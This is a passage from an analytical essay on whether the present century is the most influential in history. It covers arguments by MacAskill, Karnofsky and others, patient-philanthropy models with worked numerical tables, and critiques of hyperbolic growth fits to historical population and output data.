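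MacAskill had considered simulations himself. People in the future might run many simulations of the most influential period in history, just as historians today study the Industrial Revolution more than most other periods. If we seem to live in such a period, we should think it more likely that we are simulated. Simulated people can probably do little to affect the long-run future. MacAskill was reluctant to rely on this argument, and preferred the more mundane explanation that the arguments for the hinge of history claim are weak.

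Carl Shulman replied that the possibility should not change our actions much. Suppose there is only a one in 1,000 chance that we are the real people, but the real people can affect a trillion trillion lives. Our actions would still affect a billion trillion lives on average, nearly all of them in the case where we are real.

Shlegeris and Shulman also used the low prior to challenge MacAskill's practical advice. If money can grow for centuries, the first people to invest it for the long run have an opportunity that almost nobody after them will have. By MacAskill's own standard, it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were those people. The base-rate argument therefore doesn't favour saving over spending unless there is a reason to accept this coincidence but not the coincidence of living at the decisive time.

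Karnofsky compares his hypothesis with the alternatives. It places us among a tiny fraction of all the people who will ever live, but so does the view that humanity will take 100,000 years to spread through the galaxy.

The sceptical alternative is that humanity never settles space, because settlement proves impossible, nobody wants it, humanity destroys itself first, or aliens stop us. Being nearly certain of this would also be strange, since it requires great confidence about the limits of technology or the choices of people thousands of years from now.

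He also describes two situations that would not be strange. We could have lived in a galaxy already full of settled planets, with a long history behind us, or in a world where space travel and computers seemed impossible. Instead, settlement looks feasible and the galaxy looks empty. He thinks the best explanation is that intelligent life very rarely evolves, so our species has already passed the hardest steps. If astronomers found signs of intelligent life elsewhere, he would become much more doubtful, because whatever had kept it from spreading would probably stop us too.

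This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the hypothesis just because it makes us special, but it gives no reason to favor the 21st century over the 22nd. Karnofsky needs evidence about AI to argue for the earlier date. *Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky, 2021) argues that it is less extraordinary than it sounds to claim that transformative AI will arrive within a few decades. Even if AI arrives in 2050, a later century could still matter more.

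### Ten rivals, or only one

MacAskill moves a long way from his prior. Economic growth as fast as today's can't last, so periods like ours must be rare. He writes that if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, we should assign a probability of at least 10% to living in the most influential 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is 0.1% for each, the bottom of the range he gave in 2019.

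*Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* notes as a drawback that MacAskill's later chapter doesn't give numbers for his prior or his final view. In 2019, he moved from a prior of one in 100,000 to a final view of between 0.1% and 1%, which requires a Bayes factor of about 100 to 1,000. He based that update on informal arguments about growth and our early place in history. This makes it harder to insist that informal arguments about AI or engineered diseases could never justify an equally large update.

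A donor also has far fewer centuries to compare. Nobody can reliably pass money on to people a million years from now, so a donor only needs to ask whether resources will do more good today than at any later time they could reach. MacAskill considers a restricted version of the claim that covers only the next 1,000 years. The table shows how the chance that this century is the most influential depends on the number of centuries compared, if we treat them all as equally likely.

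| Centuries compared, including ours | Prior for the 21st | With a Bayes factor of 3 | With a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 25% | 92% |
| 2 (the 21st and 22nd) | 50% | 75% | 99% |

If there are a million candidate centuries, the claim that the decisive time is now remains very unlikely even given "decisive" evidence, but if there are only ten, the same evidence makes it likely. If the choice is only between the 21st century and the 22nd, evidence no stronger than that from a single good trial would make one clearly more likely than the other.

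MacAskill has two replies to this way of narrowing the question. First, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden AI takeover implies that ours is the most important time *ever*, so the low prior still counts against both that picture and acting on it. Second, we can't be certain that money will never reach people more than 1,000 years away. If it did, it might have grown into a large share of the world's wealth, so even a small chance of this could matter.

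His better point is that most reasons to think our time is special, such as fast growth and life on a single planet, apply to the next few centuries as well. Their Bayes factor can be huge when we compare the 21st century with the year 500,000 but close to 1 when we compare it with the 22nd. In the last row of the table, they would leave the probability at about 50%.

Ord's prior also gives the two centuries nearly equal chances of being decisive. If the chance of a decisive event is 5% in each century that begins without one having occurred, the 21st century has a 5% chance and the 22nd has a 4.75% chance. Deciding which century matters more therefore requires evidence that applies to one and not the other, such as a forecast of when AI will arrive or MacAskill's separate argument that later people will know more.

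### Why MacAskill came to trust detailed reasoning more

In 2025 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that since about 2017 he had been comparing two ways of making predictions. An "outside view" starts from base rates and broad trends. On this view, we could have lived at any time, technology has advanced at a fairly steady pace for 100 years, and we should expect that pace to continue. An "inside view" starts from how the thing being predicted works.

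Two forecasts can disagree even when both extend a trend. In January and February 2020, somebody who looked at the previous few decades would have expected ordinary life to continue, but anyone who looked at the growth in coronavirus infections could see that it would soon be disrupted. MacAskill's other examples include solar power, AI, and forecasts of when a vaccine would be ready. Some people who reasoned this way had bet their own money on it and earned far more than the market average.

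This matters for his charge that the claim is fishy, because that charge depended on how badly people reason about such things. If a group has a good record of noticing when a trend is about to break, we should be slower to assume they are wrong when they say another is about to break.

It is hard to tell how much less. MacAskill made the comparison informally and said he wished he had been more rigorous. It is easy to remember the successes of people you know and forget their failures. All his examples concern things people could measure within a few years, while a claim about the most influential time in history depends on what happens over thousands of years. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, who tend to rely on base rates, don't share many of his views.

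He gave more specific reasons about AI. Since 2017, researchers had documented rapid growth in the computing power used for training and in the efficiency of the methods. AI models were also doing fairly well on tests of machine learning research, the skill they would need to speed up their own development. And he expected the one-time surge in AI investment to bring an unusually large amount of progress within five to ten years.

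That surge gives the 2020s and 2030s an advantage that the 2120s will almost certainly lack, whereas humanity may still live on a single planet then. But it supports an early date for advanced AI much more directly than it supports the claim that nothing as important will come later.

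## Whether later generations will have more influence than we do

MacAskill's second argument against the hinge of history claim, which he calls the inductive argument, favours the 22nd century over the 21st. He argues that influentialness, the expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly, has risen over time, mostly because people have gained knowledge and better opportunities. Both should keep improving, so the people to whom we could pass our resources will probably be more influential than we are, which is a reason to save for them.

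### The record since 1600

MacAskill compares us with a well-educated European in 1600. Nobody then knew that an asteroid or a supervolcano could threaten humanity, and nobody could have prevented it. This person had no modern physics, biology or social science, and couldn't have known how vast the future might be. MacAskill thinks their moral beliefs were an even bigger handicap. They believed that women and people of other religions mattered less than Christian men, and their society celebrated torture. If they had set up a fund to improve the world, it might well have paid for the persecution of heretics, so we should prefer that they had left the money to us.

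He allows one possible exception. Religious institutions can preserve values for centuries, so someone in 1600 might have been able to influence people's beliefs for a very long time.

The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is closer, because by then people could have known that new technology might endanger everyone. The computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good had identified possible risks from AI by 1970. But a donor who took them seriously could have done little, since nobody knew what kind of AI would succeed. Scientists did not develop the idea of nuclear winter until the 1980s, and they came to agree that people were changing the climate only between the 1970s and the 1990s. Population ethics, the study of how to value lives that might come into existence, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. MacAskill finds it hard to believe that anyone would reliably have put existential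 risk first without that field.

He also considers donors who only want to help people in their own time, and thinks their influence has risen even though the world has become much richer. Cheap life-saving medicine for the world's poorest people didn't exist in the 1920s. By the 1970s it did, and eradicating smallpox turned out to be extraordinarily good value. But aid had also failed many times, and he doubts that a donor could have picked out smallpox eradication in advance.

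We still don't know how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, or how likely civilization would be to recover from a smaller one. Nobody has a good theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. An answer to any of these questions could change where a careful donor sends their money.

### Why the trend might not continue

MacAskill's examples mostly compare earlier people with us. Mogensen points out that MacAskill says little about whether people in, say, 1600 were more influential than people before them. If influence had been flat for millennia and then jumped in the 20th century, his comparisons would look much the same. Influence would also have risen up to the present if we were now close to its peak.

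*Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* suggests that what looks like moral progress in the historical record may be only changing fashion. People who lived closer to our time tend to think more like us, so their values would seem better to us even if values had changed without improving. In that case, people in 2126 will probably have moved away from our values, and we would do better to spend our money ourselves than leave it to them. This seems too sceptical about changes like the abolition of slavery. Still, a donor can't know in advance which of their successors' new beliefs will be improvements.

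Even a firm believer in moral progress might expect influence to fall over time. If longtermism becomes popular, today's few longtermists can fund work that is neglected now but would have thousands of other funders in the 22nd century. Opportunities also disappear as people take them, as happened with the eradication of smallpox.

On the other side, MacAskill argues that in a stable world, people who plan far ahead can choose projects that produce benefits only after a century, which almost everyone else neglects. They lose this advantage when technology changes quickly and unpredictably, so our time may suit them badly. But rapid change would also make it harder to keep a fund safe until a calmer time.

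### Spending in 2026 or in 2126

Trammell's model combines the sum spent, diminishing returns and influentialness to calculate how much better today's opportunities would have to be to justify spending now.

Suppose a donor has $1 million in 2026 and can earn 5% a year after inflation, so the money would grow to about $131 million by 2126. If donations had no diminishing returns, spending the money in 2026 would do more good only if 2026 were more than about 131 times as influential as 2126.

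Returns probably do diminish, and for a small donor they depend on how much everyone else is spending on the same cause. Suppose that total grows by 4% a year, in line with the world economy and one percentage point more slowly than the donor's savings, so that it is about 50 times as large in 2126. If η, which sets how quickly returns fall, is one half, an extra dollar will then do about a seventh as much good as it would at today's level of funding. If η is 1, it will do about a fiftieth as much. The gain from waiting shrinks from 131-fold to 18.5-fold in the first case and 2.6-fold in the second. The donor's share of the world economy also grows 2.6-fold over the century.

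The donor might also lose the money. The table gives the break-even point, the ratio of 2026's influence to 2126's at which spending now does as much good as waiting.

| Yearly chance of losing the fund | No diminishing returns | η = 0.5 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 131 | 18.5 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 48 | 6.8 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 17 | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Where the number is below 1, spending now can be better even if people in 2126 will have more influence than we do. With η at 1 and a 2% yearly chance of loss, for example, they would have to be almost three times as influential as we are to justify waiting. Compound growth is a strong reason to save only if returns diminish slowly and the fund is quite safe.

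The behaviour of other donors can also favour waiting. Suppose impatient donors give a cause $90 million this decade but only $10 million the next. With η at one half, an extra dollar does three times as much good in the second decade, even before interest. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, found that a patient donor who shares a cause with impatient ones often does best to invest everything until rich enough to subsidise the others' future spending. He concluded that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

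Most doesn't mean all. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a rule for the share of a fund to spend each year, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's work in 1928:

(rη − r + δ) / η

Here r is the rate of return and δ is the discount rate. For someone who cares equally about every generation, δ mainly reflects the annual chance that later spending will become impossible or pointless. The rule assumes that opportunities stay equally good and that nobody else funds the cause.

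If η is 1, the formula reduces to δ. Ord's one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe per century is about 0.18% a year, so a donor who worried about nothing else would spend 0.18% of the fund each year. Adding a 1% yearly risk of losing the fund raises this to about 1.2%. If η is one half, the return is 5% and δ is below 2.5%, the formula gives a negative number. No plan is then best, because the donor could always do more good by waiting longer.

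MacAskill doesn't think the inductive argument leads to waiting forever. Learning must slow eventually, and may already have slowed over the last 50 years. Each generation that waits also leaves less of the future to improve. At some point the drawbacks of waiting outweigh the benefits, and he thinks donors might then spend heavily at particularly pivotal moments.

### What counts as an investment

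Mogensen thinks the inductive argument is unclear about what it compares. To account for past people's ignorance and moral errors, he suggests asking what they would have chosen if they had tried to do the most good. This needs an awkward addition because influentialness covers only direct spending. We have to imagine someone in 1600 who wanted to do the most good specifically by spending directly, even if they would have preferred to invest.

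His deeper objection concerns the distinction between spending and investing. People in 1600 could affect us and we can't affect them, so it seems odd that later people could be more influential. MacAskill's definition allows this because it counts much of what earlier people achieve through their successors as investment. Whether later people have more influence therefore depends heavily on what investment includes.

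MacAskill counts both financial investment and time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment. Mogensen asks about spending *money* to recruit altruists, or making existing altruists more powerful without adding to their number. These seem to be investment too. Yet when MacAskill discusses 1600, he treats shaping a society's values as a possible form of direct influence. In a 2020 interview published by Wiblin and Harris, he described effective altruism as a culture that could be influential for a very long time, and said that creating ideas that spread has a good record of long-run influence. It is hard to say whether founding such a movement is direct influence or investment.

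People invest, on one natural definition, when they use resources for the sake of the distant future rather than an immediate benefit. By that definition, everything longtermists do for the far future is an investment, including preventing extinction, so they have no choice to make between spending and investing.

A more workable line might depend on who makes the final decision. Saving money in a fund or recruiting someone lets later people decide how to use those resources, while buying a vaccine means we have already decided. Research and education would fall somewhere in between, but this definition at least fits MacAskill's question of whether we or our successors should choose.

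Mogensen also objects that a rising trend in the good done by direct spending wouldn't be enough to favour saving. Suppose a dollar spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600, 5 in 1920 and 10 today, and that a dollar invested at each date did exactly as much. Direct spending does more good over time, but nobody ever had a reason to prefer saving.

He is right that MacAskill never makes this second comparison. But the two figures can't vary independently, because the value of an investment depends on both how much it grows and how much good the money can do later. Leaving diminishing returns aside, if savings grow and opportunities improve, investing must do more good than spending now. The two options are equally good only if savings shrink as fast as opportunities improve. If the good a dollar can do doubles every century, for instance, a donor would have to expect to lose half of their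 savings every century, even after interest. That expectation may well have been right in 1600, when war, confiscation or bad management could easily have destroyed a fund. Whether it is right now depends on how safely money can be kept until the 22nd century.

### Whether the money would arrive

The most recent public exchange on this was in December 2025. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) lists several ways a long-lived foundation could fail, including bad management, political upheaval and changes in the law. Bouchard cites Thorstad, who notes that patient philanthropy is already illegal in most Western democracies. Bouchard thinks countries that still allow it, such as England, would almost certainly ban it if foundations ever became as rich as the projections imply.

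That last point is a serious problem for the compound-growth figures. The yearly risk of loss would probably rise as the fund grew. While $17 million can sit in an index fund unnoticed for decades, a visible share of the world's wealth with no plans to spend it would attract governments, lawsuits and ambitious managers. The 17,000-fold gain over 200 years is therefore much less believable than the first tenfold gain.

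Bouchard also compares how many lives a donor could save by giving now or by investing the money for a century first. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million lives today. Invested at 7% for 100 years, it grows 868-fold to $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, more than 1,300 times what it costs today, and the larger sum would save only about 1.2 million lives.

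This example runs against MacAskill's trend, since people in 2126 would surely know more about medicine than we do but would still save fewer lives per dollar. Bouchard admits that the result depends heavily on how fast poor countries grow. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* reaches the opposite conclusion with a model in which an extra dollar is worth less to people the more they consume. In such a model, waiting helps as long as savings grow faster than the recipients' incomes.

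Bouchard's other argument is that poor people could invest the money themselves, so they gain nothing when a foundation holds it for them. Trammell replied in the comments that people tend to care more about the present than the future, and more about themselves than their descendants, so a donor who cares equally about every generation should be more patient than the recipients would like. He added that his argument is compatible with a significant yearly risk that the money will be seized, and with returns that sometimes fall below economic growth. It implies only that some later time is probably better for giving than now, not that waiting exactly 100 years is. He thought the practical worries probably don't outweigh this, "but they might."

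Trammell's claim is more modest than the usual slogans about patient giving, and easier to defend. It also gives less support to the view that the 22nd century will matter more than the 21st, because the better time to give could be 2035.

Few donors have acted on the idea. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* holds about $3.2 million. It describes itself as an emergency fund for humanity, and Trammell is on its committee. The fund is prepared to wait years, decades or even centuries for an exceptional opportunity, and until then it makes one small grant a year for practice. In September 2025 it gave $5,393 to METR, a group that measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing. If the fund earned 5% a year and received no more donations, it would have roughly $430 million in 2126.

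Even if the money is safe, values can change, and this creates a tension in the case for saving. The inductive argument favours later people partly because they will have corrected our moral mistakes, but a donor who leaves money to people with very different values risks funding things the donor would hate. The person in 1600 would have been horrified by much of what we would do with their savings. We think they should have trusted us anyway, but we are not neutral judges of that.

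### If AI comes first

Advanced AI could make saving much more rewarding. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that wealth has not been able to pile up without limit because capital needs workers. Hammers, for example, become less valuable when there aren't enough hands to use them. Full automation would remove this limit. In his introduction to the essay, Patel predicts that inequality will keep growing and that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors will control all the galaxies. In Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell also discusses why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones, which would undermine Bouchard's calculation.

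If Trammell and Patel are right, a charitable fund invested before automation might hold a much larger share of the world's wealth afterwards. But they see this inequality as a problem to solve, and any solution, such as heavy taxes on capital, could take the fund too.

A lock-in would be worse for savers than taxes, because people in 2126 would have the money but little left to influence. If savings are otherwise safe, the chance of a complete lock-in before 2126 would have to be about 62% to cancel the gains from compound growth when η is 1, and about 95% when η is one half.

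These figures still understate the case for spending early, since they include only what later people would lose. If values are about to become permanent, people alive beforehand may also have an exceptional chance to affect which ones do. MacAskill's chapter mostly sets aside the yearly risk of extinction and lock-in because Trammell's model includes it in the discount rate. *Some initial thoughts* finds this odd. The complaint seems fair, since a donor choosing between two dates needs to count that risk wherever it appears in the model.

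The donor also has more than two dates to choose from. Over five years a 5% return adds only 28%, so the choice between 2026 and 2031 depends almost entirely on which year offers better opportunities. Someone who expects AI to settle the future around 2050 has no reason to save for the 22nd century. They might still save until 2040, when the fund would have nearly doubled and people might understand AI far better, but they would risk the transition coming before then.

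## Long-run growth as one continuous acceleration

Karnofsky and others who expect a transition soon rely partly on the claim that the human economy has grown faster as it has become larger. If that is right, and the pattern resumes, growth could soon rise from a few per cent a year to a much higher rate.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Ordinary compound growth has a constant rate, so an economy takes equally long to double whatever its size, and it never becomes infinite. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with size:

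growth rate = s × y<sup>B</sup>

Here y is the size of the population or the economy, s is a constant, and B sets how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, the growth rate stays constant. If B is 1, an economy that is twice as large has twice the growth rate. Growth accelerates whenever B is above 0.

Suppose B is 1 and the first doubling takes 1,000 years. The second then takes 500 years, the third 250, the fourth 125, and so on. The total approaches 2,000 years, so the curve reaches infinity at that point. In general, each doubling takes 2<sup>−B</sup> times as long as the one before. With a smaller positive B, the curve still reaches infinity, but later.

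The exact solution is

y = (s × B × (T − t))<sup>−1/B</sup>

where t is the current date and T is the date at which y becomes infinite. The growth rate at any earlier time is 1/(B × (T − t)), which depends only on B and on how much time is left. If B is 1, growth is 1% a year a century before the end and 10% a year a decade before it.

No population or economy can become infinite, so the formula must fail before T. It could still describe the past well.

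### Doomsday on a Friday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve of this kind to world population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. But people can communicate and cooperate, so the three suspected that a larger human population might become better at keeping its members alive. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found that this formula fitted them with a typical error of about 7%:

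population = 179 billion / (years left)<sup>0.99</sup>

In the equation above, this makes B almost exactly 1. The best-fitting end date was 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Yakovenko (2025) says in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the day was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. The original paper also predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve.

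The fit was still impressive. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his time to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The formula was less accurate for the distant past, placing the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

In 2023 there were a little over 8 billion people. The table compares the 1960 formula with actual population. The actual figures come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) up to 1990 and from Yakovenko for 2023.

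| Year | Population on the 1960 curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.1 billion |

For the first 30 years the forecast was too low. But *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) points out that population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. To keep pace with the forecast, population would have had to grow by about 2.4% a year in the 1980s, but it grew by only 1.8%. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) likewise dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s. Total population took longer to fall below the forecast because it had started above it.

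Yakovenko refitted the curve with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds that population followed a hyperbola with B near 1 only from about 1700 to 2000, and that this hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030. Before 1700, growth accelerated much more slowly, and he attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. He then replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062.

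The historical fit is more convincing than the forecast. The steep fall after 2030 mirrors the rise before it because Yakovenko chose a symmetrical formula, and he has no separate evidence about births and deaths to support it. The peak also seems too low, since 8.06 billion people were alive in 2023 and growth near 1% a year would have taken the population past it by about 2026.

### More people, more ideas

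Kremer's economic explanation for the acceleration starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. If one farmer eats a sack of wheat, nobody else can, but a better way of growing wheat can help every farmer in the world. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can benefit from all of them. In Kremer's simplest model, the growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population.

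The second part of the model comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, better technology led to more people and hardly any lasting rise in income. When food became more plentiful, population grew until the average person was about as poor as before. Kremer writes output as

output = A × p<sup>α</sup>

where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. If α is two thirds, technology that is 1% better can support about 3% more people at the same income. Population growth is then proportional to technological growth, which is itself proportional to population. The result is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1.

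Kremer's figures are roughly consistent with this. Population grew by about 0.0003% a year a million years ago, 0.06% in the first two centuries AD, and 2% in the 1960s. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth.

Populous countries have often been poor, while small ones like Belgium are rich. Kremer answers this objection by arguing that Belgium is rich because it has the skills and institutions to use technology, most of which other people invented. Once ideas can spread between countries, the size of the connected population matters more than the size of any one country.

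The acceleration also doesn't depend on each invention improving technology by the same percentage. Kremer considers the case in which each one adds a fixed amount, so its proportional effect shrinks as technology advances. With α at two thirds, the population growth rate would still rise with roughly the two-thirds power of population (B of about 0.67), and the curve would still reach infinity.

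### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's simplest model assumes that population adjusts instantly to any increase in output, so nobody ever gets richer. In a more realistic version, population takes time to respond, so it falls behind as technology speeds up, and incomes begin to rise. At first this makes population grow faster. But beyond a certain level of income people tend to have fewer children, so the population growth that helped speed up technology eventually declines.

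Women worldwide had about five children each on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the average family to slightly more than two children. Families have come close to that size mostly through people's own choices. One explanation is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

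Richer societies no longer turn extra output into extra people. Karnofsky expects AI to repair this break in the feedback loop.

### Roodman's estimate

David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, looked at economic output instead of population. He thinks output is a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate, and it has kept growing as birth rates have fallen.

He gives an example of how reinvestment could speed up growth. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation, the economy has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 units to 6 and output rises to 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold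 in the second.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fits a version of the hyperbolic equation to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. The estimates start with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total at 1990 prices. By 2019 the total had reached $73.6 trillion, about 15 and a half doublings later. The model also includes random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, whose effects carry over into later growth.

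His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years, and the chance that it never does is about one in 10<sup>69</sup>. That last figure assumes the equation has the right form, so it is very weak evidence about the real future.

With B at 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, since 2<sup>−0.55</sup> is 0.68. If we set the shocks aside and put the end in 2047, the economy doubles in about nine years from 2019, then in six, then in four. By 2046 a doubling takes less than four months.

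The same arithmetic does surprisingly well for the distant past, given how simple the formula is. Running the curve back from 2019 through 15 and a half doublings gives a starting date of about 8200 BCE, compared with the actual starting date of 10,000 BCE.

The curve fits the present much worse. With B at 0.55 and 28 years left, growth in 2019 should have been 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. World output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.65% a year, little more than half the rate the curve implied.

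Roodman's own tests showed the same problem. He fitted the model only to the data before each date and checked how well it predicted what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so the Industrial Revolution was a sharper break than the model predicted. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been lower than predicted. These runs of errors in the same direction suggest that the model is missing something, because random shocks would produce a more even mix of high and low errors.

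Changing the output data moves the median date only a little. If Roodman adjusts all the uncertain early figures up or down together, it stays between 2043 and 2050. If he includes rough estimates back to a million years ago and yearly data after 1950, it moves to 2060. But if he fits the model to population instead of output, it moves to 2175, with a standard error of 48 years.

The date of the explosion also depends on how we treat the recent slowdown. If we keep B at 0.55 but require growth in 2019 to match the actual figure, the date moves from 2047 to about 2069. If growth instead settled at 2.5% a year and began accelerating again along a similar curve in 2050, the explosion would come around 2123. So even if the long-run pattern is real, we can't use it to determine whether an explosion would come in the 21st century or the 22nd.

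### How good is the ancient evidence?

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BCE, so any figure for it is an estimate. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote a standard source on historical population and assured readers that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

Different data sets can do little to confirm one another because they draw on the same few sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that the economic historian Angus Maddison used McEvedy and Jones to fill gaps in his data. Another well-known series combines Kremer's population figures with Maddison's figures for output per person. Roodman had to fill gaps in his pre-1500 data by assuming that income rose with population.

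*Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) is the most thorough critique. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also found very little support in recent archaeological evidence for a long hyperbolic trend. He agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks this could equally well have been a one-off change.

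Changing one ancient population estimate can turn an apparent acceleration into a slowdown. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and about every 1,130 years afterwards. If there were actually 255 million people in AD 1, 50% more than Kremer's figure, the doubling times become about 1,670 years before AD 1 and 2,040 years afterwards.

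In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the data between AD 1 and 1500 are too noisy to show much. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration but didn't support the alternative, a model with three separate periods of steady growth. That model has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. Growth also clearly kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel could answer that a single transition lasting a few centuries would produce the same acceleration.

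Garfinkel mainly tests whether growth rises in proportion to size (B = 1). Evidence against that is not evidence against every B above 0, and Roodman's estimate of 0.55 also leads to infinity. But poor data limit both sides. The data show beyond reasonable doubt that growth is much faster now than it was 10,000 years ago, but not whether it sped up smoothly or in a few jumps, as in Robin Hanson's model of successive growth eras.

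In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls the fit with accelerating growth reasonable but ambiguous, which seems about right. Such a fit is compatible with another acceleration, but it isn't a good reason to expect one by any particular date.

### Growth since the 19th century

The best data we have don't show continuous acceleration. Output per person in the United States, which has long been among the most productive economies, has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. World output grew faster in the 20th century partly because poorer countries were catching up, and that can't continue forever. Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) plots the doubling time of the world economy and finds that for most of history it fell along a nearly straight line, on course to reach zero in the early 21st century, but that this trend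 ended around 1960.

Growth may even be slower than exponential. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) argues that it rises by a roughly constant amount, rather than by a roughly constant percentage, as economists usually assume.

On a scale where American productivity was 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. That was 2.5% growth in 1947 but about 1% sixty years later, when productivity had reached 2.5. These constant steps correspond to a B of −1 in the hyperbolic equation, because the percentage growth rate halves when productivity doubles.

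The statistical evidence for the additive model is fairly strong. Jones and colleagues began by giving it a weight of only 10%, and the American data raised that close to 100%. The additive model's forecasts ten years ahead had less than half the average squared error of the exponential model's. It also did better for most of the 23 countries they examined.

US productivity since 1930 is evidence against the simplest form of "more people, more ideas". World population has roughly quadrupled since then. If four times as many people produced four times as many equally useful ideas, the yearly increases in US productivity should have become much larger, but they have stayed about the same size.

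But the steps have grown before, more than tripling in size in the United States between the early 20th century and 1950, and neither of the paper's two models could have predicted it. Productivity at the technological frontier seems to have had earlier breaks around 1650 and 1830. A hyperbolic curve fits the past 90 years poorly, but another break could still come. Additive productivity is also compatible with a long acceleration before modern times, since Kremer's model produces one even when each invention adds a fixed amount.

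Roodman replies that economists have no simple theory to explain the steady record of growth. Standard models produce constant growth because economists assume that technology or population grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. When Roodman lets output affect every input, growth almost never settles at a steady positive rate. He therefore thinks the last two centuries might be a temporary departure from the longer pattern. Growth could accelerate even as ideas become harder to find, if investment in finding them rises fast enough.

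The economist Charles Jones has a rival explanation, which Kremer discusses. If each discovery makes the next one harder, steady technological progress requires a growing number of people to look for ideas. In the long run, technology then grows at the rate

n / (1 − φ)

where n is the growth rate of population and φ, which is below 1, measures how much existing technology helps or hinders new discoveries. If φ is one half and population grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. If population stops growing, technological growth gradually fades towards zero.

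A shrinking population makes the outlook worse. If φ is 0, so that each person adds the same amount to technology each year, and population falls by 1% a year forever, then all future progress equals only 100 years of progress at today's pace. In that case, if productivity is now rising by 1% a year, it can at most double, however long people survive.

Roodman doubts that population growth explains the steady growth in income per person. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person grew at much the same pace. Defenders of the theory can reply that American inventors use ideas from the whole world, and that a growing share of people now do research. But that share can't rise forever. If population peaks late in this century and nothing replaces the missing researchers, most of the resulting slowdown will come in the 22nd century or later.

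### An unstable system

Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite in 2047, or ever. He thinks an infinity in a model means that something the model leaves out has become important. For example, the time new ideas take to spread would be enough to prevent infinite output. But growth could still become enormous before such delays stopped it, and he considers AI the most plausible cause.

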